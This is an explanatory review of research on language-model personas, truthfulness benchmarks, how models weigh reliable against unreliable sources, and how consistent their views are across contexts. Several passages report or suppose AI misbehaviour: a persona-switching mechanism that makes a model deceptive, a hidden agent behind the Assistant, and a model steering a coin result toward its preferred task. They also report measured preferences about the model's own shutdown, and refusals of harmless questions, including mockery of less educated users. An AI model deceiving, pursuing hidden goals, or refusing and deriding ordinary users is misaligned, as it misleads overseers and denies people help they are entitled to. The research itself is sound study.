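The wording of a prompt can greatly change how often a model answers truthfully. Andreas reports results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen because the most common answer online is wrong. Accuracy rose from about 38% to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when it contained conspiracy theories. A simpler explanation for many false answers would be that models repeat whatever is most frequent, and this at first seemed to fit because larger models did worse than smaller ones with an ordinary prompt. But it can't explain the change in accuracy between prompts, since neither the "Professor Smith" prompt nor the conspiracy prompt included facts about the questions in the test.

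A more careful version, in which the model repeats whatever is most frequent in similar contexts, is consistent with this result. It is hard to distinguish from the mixture account, since the formula also calculates how frequent each continuation is in a given context. The two accounts differ in contexts unlike anything in the corpus, where the model has no frequencies to go on but could still infer an author. Even with Professor Smith in the prompt, 42% of the answers were wrong, so either the models lacked the knowledge or the prompt failed to bring it out.

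**Post-training can add new abilities and internal features.** Networks can learn to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from rewards alone, without human examples whose personas they could borrow. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which small pretrained models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during later training. They also cite work that found internal features specific to post-trained models, including some related to refusing requests, although such features made up less than 1% of the total in one study.

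*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that trait directions extracted from a model early in pretraining can still be used to steer the finished assistant. Such evidence may lead researchers to overestimate how much carries over because, as Marks and colleagues point out, features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret, and so easier to find, than features learned later.

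A model might pursue goals that don't belong to the character it is playing. At one extreme, an alien agent wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, the model is like an operating system that runs characters and has no goals of its own. Marks and colleagues also describe a middle position, in which post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching between personas. For example, a model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics could learn to play a character who lies. It could instead learn to switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020, which would make the system deceptive even though no character lies.

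One experiment by Marks and colleagues is hard to explain if the model merely predicts text. A user promises Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it likes if a coin lands heads and a harmful task if it lands tails, and the model then has to complete the *user's* message with the result. In one example, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Its base model usually gave the two about equal probability. This could mean that the system has preferences of its own, or that the Assistant's preferences affect how the model writes other characters. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence is enough to tell which.

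### Predictions that separate the accounts

Andreas, janus, and Shanahan and colleagues largely agree and differ mainly in emphasis. For each account, the table gives a result that would favour it over the others.

| Account | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Models repeat the most frequent answer | Hints about who is writing leave the answer unchanged unless they also carry information about burns |
| Agent models (Andreas) | Altering the model's internal representation of the author changes its answers on many unrelated subjects together |
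| Simulators (janus) | A larger base model imitates a badly informed author more faithfully than a smaller one |
| Role-play (Shanahan and colleagues) | Regenerating a reply can bring out a different character, so long as it fits the conversation so far |
| Persona selection (Marks and colleagues) | Post-training on one trait brings in others that accompany it in the corpus but were absent from the training examples |
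| Post-training builds something new | Models with different corpora and identical post-training end up as much the same assistant |
| Agency outside any persona | The system works towards the same goal whichever character is speaking, even if none of them has that goal |

Supporters of persona selection can easily adjust its prediction after the fact. Suppose post-training a model to recommend ice made it hostile to doctors. A supporter could say that people who recommend ice distrust medicine. If the model became warm and chatty instead, the same supporter could say that such advice usually comes from kind relatives. To test the prediction properly, researchers would have to measure which traits accompany the ice advice in the corpus and write down what they expect before training the model.

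## Testing whether a model tells reliable sources from unreliable ones

TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Its 817 questions cover subjects such as health, law and superstition. One asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, answered that it can help.

GPT-3, given a prompt that encouraged accuracy, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, the best result of any model in the main comparison. A person with internet access reached 94%. Larger models were generally less truthful, and the largest model in one family was 17% less truthful than a model in the same family 60 times smaller.

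Part of the small models' advantage came from uninformative answers, because the test counts any answer without a false claim as truthful, including "No comment". When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a small GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. But larger models also did worse when they had to choose between given answers, where evasive answers weren't possible. They did better on similarly worded questions that involved no misconception. Both results fit the idea that larger models had learned popular misconceptions more thoroughly.

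Joshi and colleagues cite later work in which truthfulness fell as models grew, but then rose again. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a score of 85 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. That score isn't directly comparable with GPT-3's 58% because gpt-oss-20b was rewriting its answers using retrieved documents.

A high score on TruthfulQA today is also weak evidence that a model can tell good sources from bad ones. Lin and colleagues produced 437 of the questions by writing drafts and dropping those that GPT-3 consistently got right, so the test partly reflects one old model's weaknesses. The questions and their answers have been online since 2021, and newer models may have trained on them.

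### A truthful persona

Joshi and colleagues used TruthfulQA to test their hypothesis that models represent truthful authors as a group, which the researchers call a truthful persona. Truthful authors might share a formal style or agree on certain facts, and a model could infer from a prompt whether to answer as one of them. Joshi and colleagues define "truthful" as consistent with what most specialists accept, which is also the standard for expert text.

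Their first experiment used Alpaca, a small assistant model from Stanford. They recorded its activations as it read each question, then had an automatic judge mark its answer true or false. They trained a probe on half of the questions to predict the mark from the activations alone, and tested it on the rest. The best probe reached an F1 score of about 65%. F1 combines the share of a classifier's detections that are correct with the share of actual cases it detects, and a perfect score is 100%. Predictions improved as the model read more of the question, while a probe on the instruction preceding the question did no better than guessing.

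The probe also beat guessing within five of the six largest subject categories, which suggests it learned more than which subjects Alpaca is bad at. Joshi and colleagues think it detects the style of a question or a false assumption in it. The probe could therefore respond to "How long should I keep ice on a burn?" because the question wrongly assumes that ice should be put on a burn, whether or not the model has grouped authors by reliability.

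A second experiment tested whether truthfulness spreads between subjects. Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca further on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the other 164. Facts about blood types don't help with a question about the climate, so they attribute any improvement to a change in persona. They also trained versions on false answers and on two ordinary question sets, and tested all of them on a separate collection of misconceptions from a benchmark called BIG-bench. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers:

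| Extra training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | BIG-bench, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| Trivia questions | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| Questions from web searches | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Training on ordinary question sets didn't help, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain. A fifth of the data worked as well as all of it, which suggests that the model already had much of what it needed. Truthfulness also rose on whole categories that the researchers had left out of training.

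A simpler explanation for part of the result is that the model learned to contradict the question. Joshi and colleagues point out that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer, so a model could raise its score on unrelated subjects this way. The BIG-bench results support this explanation somewhat, because the gain there was only five points, with a margin of error of more than ten. The drop after training on false answers was 23 points, so the evidence that falsehood spreads to new questions is stronger than the evidence that truthfulness does. Asking each question in two forms, such as "Does ice help a burn?" and "Is ice bad for a burn?", would expose a model that had only learned to say "no".

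### Why authors must be reliable across subjects

These experiments started from a model that was already trained, so they can't show where a truthful persona comes from. To find out, Joshi and colleagues built a small corpus of equations by invented authors. The equations use made-up operators, each with two meanings, one randomly chosen to be true. For example, if an operator's true meaning is addition and its false meaning is subtraction, applying it to 3 and 2 gives 5 as the true answer and 1 as the false one. Each line contains an author's name followed by an equation. Reliable authors use an operator's true meaning at least 80% of the time, and unreliable authors use it at most 20% of the time.

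The researchers trained a four-layer network from scratch on equations by seven authors, A to G. In the corpus, A, B and C used all four operators, but D, E, F and G used only three. G was reliable on all three and D on none. The researchers then checked which answers the network predicted when D, E, F and G used the fourth operator.

In one version of the corpus, A and B were reliable on every operator and C on none, and the network predicted true answers from G and false ones from D. In the other version, A, B and C were each reliable on only two operators, with little overlap. The clear pattern disappeared, and the network predicted false answers from G, although G had been reliable on everything so far. Joshi and colleagues explain that G most resembled an author who was wrong about the fourth operator.

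The mixture formula leads to the same reversal. Suppose authors write about burns, fevers, vaccines and shares, and are right 90% of the time on subjects they understand and 10% of the time on others. In a corpus of all-rounders and cranks, half of the authors understand all four subjects and the rest understand none. In a corpus of specialists, each author understands exactly two subjects, and every pair is equally common among authors. Half of all claims are true in either corpus.

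Now take an author who has made one correct claim each about burns, fevers and vaccines. Among all-rounders and cranks, this is almost certainly an all-rounder, who will be right about shares 90% of the time. Among specialists, the three correct claims make it less likely that shares are one of the author's two subjects:

p(understands shares) = (3 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1) / (3 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.1

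p(right about shares) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

A good predictor should therefore predict that this author will be wrong about shares. A truthful persona helps prediction only if people who are right about one subject tend to be right about others.

Joshi and colleagues also used probes to examine the network just before it answered. The probes recovered the true answer to an equation 92 to 100% of the time and the false answer 79 to 96% of the time, whichever author was named. Control probes for an unrelated operation reached at most 48%. The network seems to compute both answers and then output the one that fits the named author. If large models do the same, post-training could make an assistant more truthful by changing which answer it outputs, without teaching it new facts.

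The true meaning was chosen at random, so nothing in this corpus indicated which one it was. The network learned which authors agree with one another, and it generalized from the unreliable authors as readily as from the reliable ones. If people who recommend ice for burns also tend to recommend butter and distrust vaccines, a model could learn them as a group as easily as it learns clinicians. The task was easier than it would be on the web, because every line named its author and the false answers were as easy to compute as the true ones.

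### How a model can come to represent truth

Real web pages rarely state how reliable their authors are. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, asked whether a network could learn to tell true statements from false ones in text with no author names or differences in style. Their explanation requires only one property of the corpus, that false statements tend to appear near other false statements.

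They tested that assumption on 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as true or false. Only 2.1% of the events labelled with certainty were false, but two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because labels of this kind record whether the article presents an event as having happened, so a "false" event may be a meeting that the article correctly reports as cancelled.

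For the main experiment, they trained small networks on examples that each contained two facts. In most examples both facts were right, and in the rest random answers replaced both. A network that notices a wrong first answer can stop expecting the second to be right. If ρ is the share of true examples and there are many possible answers, the most it can save on the loss for the second answer is

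H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits

This comes to one bit when half of the examples are true, and only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Even with 99% true examples, a one-layer network learned to distinguish true statements from false ones. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches (the groups of examples processed between updates), but at that point it still predicted a correct second answer after a false first one. After about 7,500 batches, a direction separating the two kinds of statement appeared abruptly in its activations, and the network became less confident in its memorised answers after a false statement.

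Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how this happens. The network combines a signal from the answer it has memorised with a signal from the answer in the text. If the two match, they largely cancel and leave an activation vector with a smaller magnitude. A standard normalisation step then rescales the vector to a fixed magnitude, which amplifies whatever is left, including the prediction for the next answer. A match therefore makes the network more confident in its memorised facts, and a mismatch makes it less confident.

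Larger models are too complicated to check for this exact mechanism, but Llama-3-8B behaved as the theory predicts. In one comparison, the correct answer was 4.55 times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones. Adding the truth direction to the model's activations tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences.

In this account, "true" means "matches what the network has memorised", and the network memorises the most frequent answer. If most pages in a corpus recommended ice, the same mechanism would treat advice to use water as a sign of an unreliable page. The false answers in the experiment were also random, and Krestnikov's mathematics experiment suggests that falsehoods that follow a consistent rule are much harder for a model to reject.

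### Learning a source's reliability during training

Some text names its source, and a model could learn which sources to rely on. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested this by training GPT-3 further on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Each chatbot had two conflicting descriptions, one from "TechNews" and one from "BusinessNews". For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included unsourced descriptions that matched one of the two. The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did.

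| Share of unsourced descriptions that matched TechNews | Model's answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model applied each source's record to chatbots for which no other text confirmed either source, but it only had to recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues tried a version in which it had to behave as the more reliable source described, the early results were inconclusive. The experiment also treats a source as reliable when it agrees with the rest of the training text, so BusinessNews would have counted as the reliable source if the unsourced text had repeated its mistakes.

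In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a source's past reliability changes how much a model learns from its later text. They gave famous people random aliases. For example, a definition might be "xyz is Cleopatra" and a question might be "What did xyz do?" Every definition began with one of two meaningless strings of letters, which served as source labels.

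The training had two stages:

1. The model trained on definitions together with questions and answers about the aliases. The answers always fitted the definitions with one label and never fitted those with the other.
2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases, with both labels and no questions. All the information it had about their reliability came from the labels.

Afterwards, a model with 2.8 billion parameters answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable label. The difference was small, but it held up over 20 repetitions. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the labels differently, so the earlier training must have changed how it learned. If the same thing happens in pretraining, a new page from a hospital website would influence the model more than a new page from a forum, provided the hospital's earlier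 pages had helped to predict other text and the forum's hadn't.

The effect is a problem when a reliable source makes a mistake. In a version of the experiment where the labels were right 95% of the time, the model learned false definitions with the reliable label more readily than true ones with the unreliable label.

On a test that asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better with definitions carrying a completely new label than with those carrying the reliable one, a result that remains unexplained. This reversed when the researchers merged the two stages. They also found that when they trained existing language models, the effect was noticeable only in those with about a billion parameters or more. The effect weakened as batches grew. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only artificial data and leave it to others to look for the effect in real training text.

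Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information a model stores when little of its training text is useful. They wrote short biographies of invented people and calculated how many bits of that information each model had stored. In their main junk experiment, an eighth of the tokens came from biographies of people who each appeared 100 times in training. The other seven-eighths, the "junk", came from biographies of 100 million people, a pool so large that the same person would rarely appear twice.

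Models trained with the junk stored up to 20 times less information from the useful biographies than models trained without it, even though both had the same number of exposures to those biographies. With 300 exposures to each useful fact instead of 100, the gap shrank to about threefold. Adding a special token to the start of every useful biography cut the gap to twofold at 100 exposures and removed it at 300, even though the models were never told what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph.

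The two groups of biographies were equally well written and equally true, although these findings are often cited in arguments for removing bad web pages. The junk was harmful because it was varied and almost never repeated. When the researchers replaced it with many variations on the lives of 1,000 people, the models learned the useful facts as well as before. Thousands of pages repeat the advice to put ice on a burn, so it is much closer to this repetitive text. It might take up little of a model's memory, and the model would probably learn it very well.

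### Sources shown in the prompt

Researchers need far fewer resources to test how a model treats sources if they put conflicting documents in its prompt. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) did this with documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters. A model wrote them in the style of sites ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to 4chan, an anonymous forum known for provocation and jokes, and each document came with a web address. The prompts included an instruction to disregard untrustworthy sources.

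The table shows how often three of those models failed, in per cent:

| Task | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when only 4chan has the answer | 99.5 | 99.2 | 37.3 |
| Give Britannica's answer when 4chan contradicts it | 10.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Keep 4chan's claims out of a summary | 19.7 | 40.7 | 6.7 |

A model that nearly always chooses Britannica over 4chan can evidently tell them apart. Yet GPT-4o and o3 repeated 4chan's claim almost every time when they had no better source. Reddit was a harder case. When it was paired with a reliable source, its claims still appeared in 57 to 87% of these models' summaries, depending on the model and the reliable source.

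All the models Ahdritz and Kleiman tested could identify the better source when asked, but they didn't consistently act on that judgement. In a version based on real news articles, Gemini was asked the colour of Colin Powell's shirt. It explained that Reuters was more trustworthy than the unknown source contradicting it, but still answered that it didn't know. Models that reasoned before answering generally did better. All these models are now old, so the failure rates may be out of date.

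Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, ran a more tightly controlled test on 13 open models. They showed each model two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place or event, and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They then attributed the tables to different invented sources and measured how much the probabilities changed. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual.

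Repetition reversed this preference. When the prompt showed a social media user's table twice and the government's table once, all 13 models switched to the user's answer, with an average shift of 30 points from the same contest without repetition. Showing identical tables from two different users produced a shift of 34 points. But when a single table carried both users' names, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favored the government's answer. The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text, and much less to the number of people who agreed.

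Schuster and colleagues also told the models to judge the credibility of the sources and ignore simple repetition. This helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Extra training combined with a similar instruction worked better on the one small model they tried it on, reducing the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

### Why prompts don't settle what happens in training

Conflicting documents in a prompt appear side by side, with their sources attached. In pretraining, a hospital's page on burns and a forum thread about putting ice on them may be billions of tokens apart. Ahdritz and Kleiman note that developers usually leave out where each page came from, so a model has to recognise sources mostly by their style.

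The loss rewards a model for predicting both forum threads and hospital pages. Recognising an unreliable author may therefore help the model learn that author's errors, because it can use the author's style to predict when to expect them.

A model may fail a prompt test for reasons unrelated to pretraining. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that an Alibaba model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading material to the prompt, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. As in *HealthContradict*, the model still contained the correct information. Assistants also learn in post-training to use the documents that users give them, which could make them repeat claims from bad sources even if pretraining had taught them to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones.

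When a model favours reliable sources in a prompt, the result is just as ambiguous. The models that favoured government agencies had all been through post-training, which may have taught them this preference. They could also have learned from other people's writing that official sources are respected, without having learned any more from government pages than from forums. The same doubt applies to tests with real names. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) studies how models that process both images and text treat eight news outlets, and compares this with the outlets' ratings on the website Media Bias/Fact Check. A model could match those ratings by learning the outlets' reputations, even if it had learned equally well from their articles and everyone else's.

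Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared prompts with training. When they put the definitions before the questions instead of in separate training documents, the model used them to answer, but the source labels had no apparent effect on later learning. Prompt-based and training-based tests can therefore give different results even with the same statements and labels.

A more realistic experiment would need pages about facts that no model could have learned elsewhere, such as the effects of an invented burn ointment. Researchers could write hospital pages that advise against the ointment and forum threads that recommend it, add both to a pretraining corpus in equal amounts, and later ask the model about the ointment without mentioning either source. A second model would train on the same corpus with the hospital and forum advice swapped. If both models gave the hospitals' advice, the source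 would have determined their answers. If both advised against the ointment, they would probably have been relying on what they had learned about home remedies from other text.

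## Measuring whether a model's views hold together across contexts

If a model has learned several conflicting personas, its answers should change with the context, and its answers to unrelated questions should change together. Testers can check this by rewording the questions, translating them, giving the model a role, or putting the questions inside a task such as writing a news article. They also have to repeat every version, because the software usually picks a model's words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce "yes" on one run and "no" on another.

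### Separating context from chance

Suppose a tester asks two models, in many contexts, whether ice is good for a burn. One is steady and answers yes 50% of the time in every context. The other is split and answers yes 80% of the time in half of the contexts, perhaps the chatty ones, and 20% of the time in the rest. Both answer yes 50% of the time overall, so the tester can't tell them apart by their averages.

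The variance can. If agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as 0, an answer that has a probability p of being 1 has a variance of p(1 − p). The total splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance within contexts + variance between context averages

The split model's answers have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 within each context. Its context averages, 0.8 and 0.2, are each 0.3 from the overall average of 0.5, so the variance between contexts is 0.3² = 0.09.

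| | Steady model | Split model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement | 50% | 50% |
| Variance within contexts | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Variance between contexts | 0 | 0.09 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The intraclass correlation is the variance between contexts divided by the total variance. It is 0 for the steady model and 0.36 for the split one. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) uses the same ratio to check how reliably a model answers when it stands in for different survey respondents.

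A tester who collects only one answer per context can't tell the two models apart, because both answer "agree" half the time and "disagree" half the time. Ten answers per context are better, but the steady model's context averages will still vary by chance, with a variance of 0.25 / 10 = 0.025. The tester has to subtract this before attributing any variance to the context. With 200 answers per case, as *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) collected in its survey experiments, chance adds only about 0.001.

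A real difference between contexts on one claim still isn't evidence of a persona. Suppose the split model also agrees half the time that doctors hide cheap cures, again with 80% agreement in half the contexts and 20% in the rest. If it leans towards this claim in the same contexts where it favours ice, it will endorse both claims 34% of the time. If the two sets of contexts are unrelated, it will endorse both only 25% of the time. Only the higher rate suggests that the model has learned the two beliefs as a set.

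Testers also have to make sure that a new wording doesn't change the question. "Is ice good for a burn?" and "Do people put ice on burns?" have different correct answers. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires reworded prompts to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format and scoring. The most informative design combines every wording with every role, language and task, which shows how much each affects the answers, but it quickly gets large. Five wordings, four roles, three languages and four tasks make 240 contexts, and twenty answers in each make 4,800 answers about a single claim.

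### From opinion surveys to tests of consistency

Early studies mostly gave models opinion surveys written for people and reported the answers as the models' views. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) recount in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* that Santurkar and colleagues (2023) gave a large American survey to a range of models and found a left-leaning bias. Röttger and colleagues (2024) then objected that such studies had done too few checks, and found that several models changed their answers when the wording changed or when they could answer freely instead of choosing an option.

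Moore and colleagues tested this more broadly, with about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They compared answers across paraphrases, translations, related questions, and multiple-choice and open formats. Large models were about as consistent as the 165 people in the study, or more so. The models were less consistent on controversial subjects such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving.

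Moore and colleagues found that base models were more consistent than their post-trained versions, which is surprising if a base model is a mixture of many speakers. But they compared the probabilities that a model gave to each option, and on that measure a model that is undecided in every context is perfectly consistent. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* instead measured how much a model's answers varied when it was given the same case repeatedly. Base models' answers were more brittle and more often invalid, while post-trained models varied less than people do. Base models could therefore vary little between contexts and a lot within each one, which would reconcile the two results.

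Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, measured eight models' preferences about 15 matters, including being shut down and losing their memory between conversations. The study changed only the method of asking, using five methods such as having the models choose between two situations or state how much of one outcome is worth another. Of the variance that distinguished one model from another, 87.6% depended on the method and only 12.4% was consistent across methods. In simulated data where the method had no effect, the method-dependent share stayed below 36.5% in 95% of cases. Hung estimates that a study would need about 38 methods to measure a model's ranking of the 15 matters reliably.

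These numbers come from a short research sprint and cover only five of the eight models, because the other three, including Claude, gave too few usable answers. The methods also differ so much that they may not all measure the same thing. Still, when two surveys find different preferences in the same model, the difference may come entirely from how the questions were asked.

### When the task changes

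In real use, a model usually answers as part of a larger task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether the task affects the values a model expresses. They had five models choose between paired options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no stated task. The models reasoned briefly in that context before choosing.

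One experiment had models compare 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" and which has a higher life expectancy. The researchers repeated each question 20 times per context and in both orders. They compared every pair of contexts for each model and trait, and 37% of these 300 comparisons showed a significant difference. The share was 40% for subjective traits and 31% for objective ones. On Llama-3.3-70B, changing the context also produced significant differences in 37% of comparisons, while paraphrasing the question did so in only 10% and changing the temperature in 5%, about what chance would produce.

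A second experiment covered 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, money gained or owed, animals saved and the model's own shutdown. The broad order hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts (1 would mean identical rankings). Smaller differences were less stable, and 61% of outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least one pair of contexts. Trhlik and colleagues also calculated how much of one outcome a model would trade for another. This exchange rate changed by an average of 1.55-fold between two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, but that overstates the typical change because the highest and lowest of five noisy estimates would differ even if context had no effect.

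When asked the question with no stated task, all five models ranked richer countries higher than they did on average across contexts, so the usual survey format is not a neutral baseline. In the experiment on outcomes, contexts involving Reddit differed most from the others.

The differences were much smaller when models wrote freely. Nine models each wrote 2,500 texts across the five contexts, and scores for emotion and personality typically differed from the baseline by about 0.3 percentage points. Forced choices may exaggerate the effect, since a slight change in a nearly even preference can reverse the answer.

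### Worldviews and conversations

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave two psychological questionnaires to eight models from six developers. One has 18 items on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, with scores from 5,171 adults for comparison. The other has 42 questions about subjects such as human nature, truth and morality, with no human scores. Each model answered both questionnaires ten times.

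The models scored below the human average on all four scales of the 18-item questionnaire. Their scores varied little between repetitions and barely changed when the prompt included "You are a philosopher" or "You are an AI agent". Answers to the longer questionnaire changed more, and most when the prompt described a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes. This suggests that a role can change some of a model's stated beliefs while barely affecting others.

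After six of the models each held 60-message conversations with another copy of itself, their scores rose on all four scales, and they were more likely to say that truth and morality are relative. The conversations drifted towards spiritual language in four cases. Lopez-Sola and colleagues did not separate the variance between contexts from the variance within them, but scores on the short questionnaire differed little between repetitions, so chance is unlikely to explain their rise.

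*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* gives a sharper example of a conversation affecting some subjects more than others. The 2026 study tested Google's Gemma 3 27B on questions about chakras, the energy centres that some spiritual traditions place in the body. The model's accuracy fell from 77.8% with no earlier conversation to 0% after a conversation about chakras. It fell from 90% to 63.3% on questions about the model's own identity, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. If the conversation had brought out a generally unreliable persona, accuracy on general facts should have fallen further.

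### Whether conflicting personas share anything inside the model

Two personas with opposite preferences might depend on separate parts of a model, or on the same part used differently. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) investigated this in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They repeatedly offered each model a choice between two tasks from a pool of 6,000 and scored each task based on how often the model chose it. They then trained a probe to predict the scores from the model's activations while it was acting as the Assistant.

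The probe also worked on other personas the researchers created with prompts. An "evil" persona's scores correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's, so a probe that had learned only what the Assistant likes should have done worse than guessing. Instead, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.24 with the evil persona's scores. In Gemma, the researchers also steered six personas' choices between two tasks by adding the probe's direction to one task and subtracting it from the other. Reversing the sign moved the chance of choosing a given task from about 5% to about 95% on average.

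So the conflicting personas partly share an internal signal for "prefer this one" but attach it to different tasks. The sharing is incomplete, since 0.24 is a weak correlation and probes worked best on the persona they were trained on. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underlying all the personas, which is mild evidence against the idea that the Assistant is a role played by an alien agent. But prompts created these personas, so the experiment can't show that similar ones come from groups of authors in the corpus.

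### When the user seems less educated

Under the mixture formula, a prompt that sounds like a misinformed forum post makes a misinformed reply more likely. This would be a serious fault in an assistant, because people who are misinformed about burns, and so most need a correct answer, would be the least likely to get one. In a chat the user and the Assistant are different speakers, so post-training could teach a model that the user's ignorance is not evidence of the Assistant's.

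In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies of imaginary users before multiple-choice questions. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B all did significantly worse on TruthfulQA when the biography described someone with little education. Claude also did clearly worse on school science questions, but GPT-4's drop was too small to be significant. Claude refused to answer nearly 11% of questions from less educated users who weren't native English speakers, compared with 3.6% with no biography. In some refusals, it mocked the user's supposed way of speaking. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies, mostly written by a model, may be caricatures.

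Later results are mixed. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, described the user in a sentence before factual questions and told the models to answer objectively. The table gives the percentage of biomedical research questions that three Claude models answered correctly, depending on the reading level the description suggested:

| Model | No description | Advanced reader | Beginning reader |
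|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 40.2 | 40.8 | 31.0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.0 | 43.9 | 44.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 53.2 | 52.2 | 51.1 |

The oldest model did much worse for beginning readers, while the other two hardly changed. However, on a set of difficult science questions, Sonnet 3.5's score fell from 54.7% to 48.5% for a beginning reader. Descriptions of status had a different effect, with Sonnet 3 scoring higher on the biomedical questions for a high-school student (49.2%) than for a senior specialist (44.6%).

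Many errors in the study by Akpinar and colleagues were refusals or claims of ignorance. One model, told that the user was a swimmer, declined to say who invented the hovercraft because the question seemed unrelated to swimming. This looks more like confusion about the purpose of the user description than a misinformed persona.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 identities stated in the prompt in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*. Llama 3.3-70B's accuracy on TruthfulQA differed by up to 3.8 points between identities. Across the models they tested, factual accuracy varied more with education than with religion, race, career, age or gender. A probe for true and false answers was 86 to 87% accurate whichever identity the prompt gave. The model appears to have retained the information but used it differently, as in the experiments with misleading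 documents.

Most people don't mention their education, so indirect cues matter more in practice. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, rewrote real requests for help with writing at different levels of English and gave 5,000 versions to 34 open models. Improving one aspect of the user's English by one point on a four-point scale raised the quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five, compared with about 0.21 for a tenfold increase in model size. The models rarely copied spelling mistakes but tended to match a prompt's organisation and vocabulary. Some of the weaker prompts were also vaguer requests, which may account for part of the effect regardless of who seemed to be writing. Fluency in English is also a poor measure of education.

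Stated and indirect cues about a user's identity can have opposite effects. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), a study of race and nationality, found that two open models refused more often when some users stated their identity, and almost never when the prompt used a dialect associated with the same group. A test that relies on biographies may therefore get the direction of the effect wrong for people who write as they normally do.

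In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) placed each of 8,011 real conversations before questions about medicine, law, benefits, politics and pay, then compared the answers given to different groups of people. In some subjects, two open models changed their answers to more than half of the questions depending on the writer's ethnicity or gender. However, with so many conversations, even a tiny change can be statistically significant, and the researchers had picked the medical and legal questions on which the models were least certain. Different groups may also have talked about different things, which could explain some of the changes.

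None of these later studies repeats the 2024 experiment with the same biographies and questions on current frontier models. The evidence supports a real effect in some older and open models, though its size depends heavily on the cue. It doesn't show that today's leading assistants give worse answers to less educated people.

### Mistakes in interpreting inconsistency

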